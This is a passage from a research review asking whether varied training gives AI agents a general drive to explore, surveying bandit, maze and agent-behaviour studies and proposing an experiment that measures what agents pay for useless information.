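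Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training. Pope argues that animals learn a great deal during their lives but this learning is lost when they die, and evolution only slightly changes what the next generation inherits, whereas training directly adjusts the network that does the task and keeps every adjustment. Critics replied that this account misdescribes evolutionary history. They also objected that most arguments from precedent would fail if understanding the cause of a development made it useless as a precedent.

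Pope's distinction also matters for exploration. An animal could not inherit knowledge of the particular bushes it would find, so a rough appetite for the unfamiliar may have been the best preparation evolution could provide. Training can adjust an agent's behaviour separately in each training task, so it could produce an agent that looks around in mazes and ignores unfamiliar slot machines, without any general appetite for the unfamiliar.

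The analogy is closer for meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to learn new tasks. As Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, an outer process adjusts the network across many tasks. Within each task, the agent adapts to its experience so far, and in their method it does so without changes to the network. The outer process corresponds to evolution, and the adaptation within each task corresponds to learning during a lifetime. If varied tasks produce a general drive to explore, it should be easiest to find in agents trained this way.

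### What counts as an individual

All copies of an AI model have the same weights, the numbers set during training. If 100 copies of a model play two bandit tasks, they differ in how much they explore only because models choose their outputs partly at random. A copy that happens to explore a lot in one task is no more likely than the others to do so in the next. The correlation between exploration in the two tasks would therefore be about zero, even if every copy explored a lot in both.

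Researchers therefore have to compare agents that really differ, and there are several ways to do this:

- They can train the same design repeatedly from different random starting points. This is the closest equivalent to comparing people, and would show whether accidents of training make some agents more exploratory in general.
- They can compare checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages of one training run. These are more like one person at different ages, so a correlation might show only that exploration rises in every task as training proceeds.
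- They can compare models from different developers. These differ in size, data and general ability, any of which could create a correlation, and models from the same developer are not independent.

Agents also differ from people in what they remember and what they risk. A language model without extra memory can use only what fits in its context window, the text it can take in at once. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) was limited to three attempts per task for this reason. An agent in a simulation can start again after a fatal mistake, and several copies can try different things at once. An animal that eats a deadly berry cannot try again, so evolution may have favoured more caution than training does.

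### The same models on several kinds of task

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, analysing 27,803 records of agents at work. The agents used 80 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K3, on 12 types of task, including software engineering, research, customer dialogue and security. Another model labelled what the agent was doing at each step.

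The labels come from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two of them concern information. "Retrieval" means looking it up in documents, knowledge bases or the web, and "grounding" means exchanging it with users, tools or the environment. The table shows how consistent each model's share of such behaviour was after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the task and the software that connects the model to its tools.

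| Measure | Reliability within a type of task | Average correlation between types of task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of retrieval | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Share of grounding | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Share of planning | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Words that express curiosity | 0.94 | 0.61 |

These results resemble the human ones. Within one type of task, some models very reliably look things up more than others, but this only weakly predicts how much they do so in another type. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlations for retrieval and grounding only to about 0.33 and 0.35. Models were much more consistent in how often they used words expressing curiosity than in how often they gathered information, much as people's questionnaire answers agree with each other more than their behaviour does.

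But the labels are doubtful. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the model's labels beyond chance was 0.43 for retrieval and only 0.11 for grounding, where 1 is perfect. If the labelling model makes the same mistakes each time, the scores can be highly reliable without being right. Also, not every model did every type of task, and some of the correlations may come from as few as four models. In most of these tasks, the agent gives up little when it looks something up, so looking things up hardly counts as exploration.

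In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the same seven models, including GPT-5, on three tasks designed to require exploration. Three of the models also ran in a reasoning mode, for a total of ten settings. Each had a fixed number of queries.

In HillSearch, a model looks for the highest point on a hidden curve with many low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In TreeSearch, it uncovers rewards along branching paths. Some paths start well and then hardly improve, while others start badly and end with the best rewards. In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions the settings meet. Eighty of these conditions are identical, so a model can't score well without finding the right combination of four switches.

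With few exceptions, the models did much worse than simple programs that explored first and then concentrated on the best option found. The models tended to settle early on a mediocre solution. Dividing GPT-5's 48 queries in TreeSearch among four independent runs and keeping the best result raised its reward from 0.63 to 0.94 of the maximum. A single run could have made the same queries, so GPT-5 had been choosing its queries poorly.

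The published rewards also make it possible to check whether the ten settings kept their rank.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same task, 36 queries and 48 queries | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| HillSearch and MaxSatSearch | 0.66 |
| HillSearch and TreeSearch | −0.74 |
| TreeSearch and MaxSatSearch | −0.82 |

The models' rankings were almost the same when only the number of queries changed, but were nearly reversed in TreeSearch. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did best in TreeSearch and worst in the other two tasks (with 48 queries). GPT-5 did best in MaxSatSearch and tied for second-worst in TreeSearch.

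If these rewards mainly reflected a general willingness to explore, all three correlations between tasks should be positive. But reward is an indirect measure of exploration. In TreeSearch, following promising early results lowers reward, so a model that notices such results more quickly may do worse. The figures also come from a single version of each task and only ten settings based on seven models.

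*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) examines whether an agent behaves consistently across tasks, using 9,191 attempts by six systems to fix software problems. For each attempt, Banerjee and Raichura identified which features of the agent's behaviour, such as how often it searched or edited files, pointed to success or failure. They then measured how similar these patterns were between attempts, with 1 meaning identical. Three systems based on Llama models averaged about 0.3 between attempts at the same problem but less than 0.1 across all their attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 0.8 in both comparisons.

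An agent can therefore work in a recognisable way on one problem without having a common approach across problems. However, this measure combines 12 features, only two of which concern finding and viewing files. The large gap between the Llama systems and the others also disappeared when Banerjee and Raichura compared the features directly.

Attitudes to risk may carry over somewhat better across tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models on decisions about drones, patients and investments, and found that most made similar decisions when they had similar beliefs about risk. Grok 4 was less consistent in the drone and medical tasks.

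### How much language models explore

Even if models don't keep the same rank in how much they explore from task to task, they might all explore a lot. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents vary their behaviour at random and are not curious. To count as curious, an agent would have to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions that it expects to improve them, and keep what it has learned beyond the context window. For example, a curious agent studying a new material would run the experiment that best distinguishes between its hypotheses, while one that explores at random would generate many hypotheses and test them in any order.

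Amayuelas and colleagues base part of their case on the fact that a language model's weights stay fixed while it works. But a model can explore without changing its weights, by trying an option that looks worse, keeping the result in its context and choosing better next time. They leave open whether processing within the context could meet some of their conditions, so their argument doesn't rule out a drive to explore in the sense that matters here.

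Most experiments find that models explore too little, and that how much they explore depends heavily on how the task is presented. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) used three options, each with its own fixed reward, so a model could find the best one by trying each once. Changing only the options' names moved models from nearly the best possible performance to nearly the worst. Instructions could also steer a model towards exploring. A study that uses only one wording may therefore measure the model's associations with those words more than any tendency to seek information.

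*Look Before You Leap* (2026) is the most direct test of exploration without an external reason. It placed models in three text-based environments for up to 100 steps with no task, and scored them on the share of important places, objects and states they discovered. Models explored poorly, and letting them explore before a task sometimes made them do worse at it. An agent with a strong drive to explore should have discovered more. But developers train these models to follow instructions, so a model might do little without instructions and still seek information once it has a goal.

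*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on bandit tasks with two options. When both options gave rewards equally often, people chose each about half the time. At their most predictable settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. When one option was clearly better, the models chose it at least 95% of the time.

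Raising the randomness setting made the models switch more often but did not help them learn. Gemini's rewards fell from about 74 per 100 trials to 50, partly because some of its answers were invalid. A user can therefore change how much a model explores at random by adjusting one number, which makes it hard to treat random exploration as a property of the model itself.

Models differ in how they gather information. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) let agents scan and measure their surroundings as they moved through an uncertain environment. Most gathered information early and then headed for the goal, but some models gathered far more at the start than others.

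Reasoning before each choice seems to make language models explore more deliberately. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) estimated directed and random exploration in two bandit tasks, one with stable payoffs and one with changing ones. Reasoning increased directed exploration in both. Models that reasoned reached human levels when payoffs were stable but still failed to explore effectively when payoffs changed, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

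*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) scored how much models discovered separately from how well they used what they found. The models were particularly weak in mazes. Only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended up doing better than an agent that moved at random.

The earliest work used the horizon task. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found no sign of directed exploration in GPT-3, and *CogBench* (2024) included the task in a standard set of psychological tests for language models.

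These results count against a strong drive in the models tested, but less against Omohundro and Bostrom's original argument, which was about highly capable agents. Many of these models are old or small, and JafariRaviz and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Most had also learned mainly by predicting text, and little of their training may have rewarded them for seeking information.

### What happens when training rewards exploration

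Some agents train on many tasks in which information is useful. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent that learned to adapt to families of simulated robot tasks. On new families, its success rate was up to about 40 percentage points higher than comparison methods achieved. *Vintix II* (2026) tested another such agent on 46 new tasks without showing it any examples. The agent reached 85% of the reference score on one set of robot tasks but did only moderately well on another. Success on new tasks alone doesn't show how much reward either agent would give up for information.

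Lin and colleagues studied exploration more directly by training Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model had three attempts at each game, kept its earlier attempts in memory, and received a reward for every success. They also trained a comparison model on the same games but rewarded it for single attempts. They then tested both models on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, which neither had trained on.

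| Model | Maze success on third attempt | Mastermind success on third attempt | New states reached after one failure | New states reached after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Rewarded for single attempts | 45% | 21% | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| Rewarded across three attempts | 55% | 59% | 4.69 | 1.48 |

The model that trained across several attempts improved at both new games, so it had learned something more general than how to play the original five. But the comparison model showed most of the same increase in new states and still got slightly worse at Mastermind. Better use of information may therefore explain more of the success than a greater readiness to look for it.

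The count of new states is also an imperfect measure because it includes only cases where a model had already failed, and a model that succeeds more often fails mainly on harder cases. The prompt told the models to use information from earlier attempts, so their behaviour was not entirely spontaneous.

Jiang and colleagues show why rewarding several attempts matters. Their method, which they tested on Qwen3-4B, adds the rewards from later attempts to those from the current one but counts them for less:

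total reward = reward now + γ × reward on the next attempt + γ² × reward on the one after, and so on

Suppose an agent has two attempts and stops if it succeeds. It can guess each time, with a 30% chance of success, or use the first attempt only to gather information, which raises its chance on the second to 90%. Success on the second attempt is weighted by γ. With γ at 0.6, the value that Jiang and colleagues used, guessing is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.43, while gathering information is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With γ at 0.3, guessing is worth about 0.36 and gathering information 0.27. With γ at 0, only the first attempt counts, so gathering information is worth nothing.

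Varied tasks therefore teach an agent to explore only if it also receives credit for what it later achieves with the information it gathers. Agents trained this way had higher success rates than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 11 percentage points in Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated online shop.

Training on bandits can lead models to stop exploring too soon, even though exploration is the central problem in these tasks. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that trained language models could handle new types of bandit and games six times as long as those in training, but drifted towards greedy play, always taking the option that looks best. Greedy play often does well on average, so training can reward it even though it sometimes leaves an agent stuck with a poor option.

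According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), building a classical exploration algorithm into a language model can also work much better than relying on prompting to produce exploration. An agent that follows such an algorithm would explore reliably, but its behavior would reflect the algorithm its designers added rather than the effects of varied training.

Together, these studies give some evidence that agents can learn exploration strategies that carry over to new tasks. They don't show a general drive to explore, because information was useful in all the new games and none of the studies tested whether agents would give up reward for information they couldn't use.

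### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers have tested the same models on several different tasks, but apparently not in a way that settles this question. Zhao and colleagues measured consistency across tasks but not what agents gave up for information. JafariRaviz and colleagues used tasks that required exploration but measured only reward. A better experiment would measure what agents give up for information and vary how they are trained.

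Researchers could train one group of agents on many kinds of task and another on a single kind, with the same design, memory and total amount of training. Each agent would start from a different random point. By Hedge and colleagues' calculation, each group would need at least 84 agents to detect a correlation of 0.3. Nobody could afford to train that many of the largest language models, but Lin and colleagues' training took only 100 update steps from an existing model, so many runs on that scale may be feasible. But agents built from one existing model would all share its earlier training, so a set of small networks trained from scratch would be a useful check.

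Every agent would then do several new tasks with little in common, such as a bandit task, patch foraging, a maze with an optional map, and a document search in which each query uses up points. In each task, the researchers would offer information in exchange for different numbers of points. The agent could use the information in some rounds but not in others. Its score would be the most points it gives up for the information minus the number of points the information is worth. An agent that gives up as many as 8 points for information worth 5 would score 3, and one that gives up 2 points for useless information would score 2. To compare tasks, researchers could express these scores as a share of the points available.

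The experiment would also have to vary the wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) draws a distinction between stability and consistency that would suit this experiment. An agent is stable if it behaves the same way when researchers rephrase a question or reorder the options, and consistent if it does so when the task itself changes, for example from an abstract bet to a realistic situation. If a new wording changes the scores as much as a new task does, researchers can learn little about the agents from a low correlation between tasks.

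Repeated runs are easier with agents than with people, because researchers can erase an agent's memory and start again. If a single run has a reliability of only 0.3, the average of 20 runs has a reliability of about 0.9. Measurement error would then hardly affect the correlations.

The researchers would report the average scores separately from how well agents keep their rank.

| Price paid for useless information | Agents' ranking across tasks | Most likely explanation |
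|---|---|---|
| Above zero for nearly all agents in every task | Stable | A shared drive that is stronger in some agents |
| Above zero for nearly all agents in every task | Unstable | A shared drive, with other differences specific to each task |
| Above zero in some tasks only | Unstable | Separate habits for different tasks |
| Above zero for some agents only | Stable | A lasting trait of some agents, but no shared drive |
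| About zero for nearly all agents | Either | No drive, even if agents buy useful information |

Comparing the two groups would test the original argument. If, in unfamiliar tasks, agents with varied training give up more reward for information than it is worth and agents with narrow training do not, varied training has produced a general drive to explore. If varied training only makes agents better at judging what information is worth, it has taught them a skill instead.
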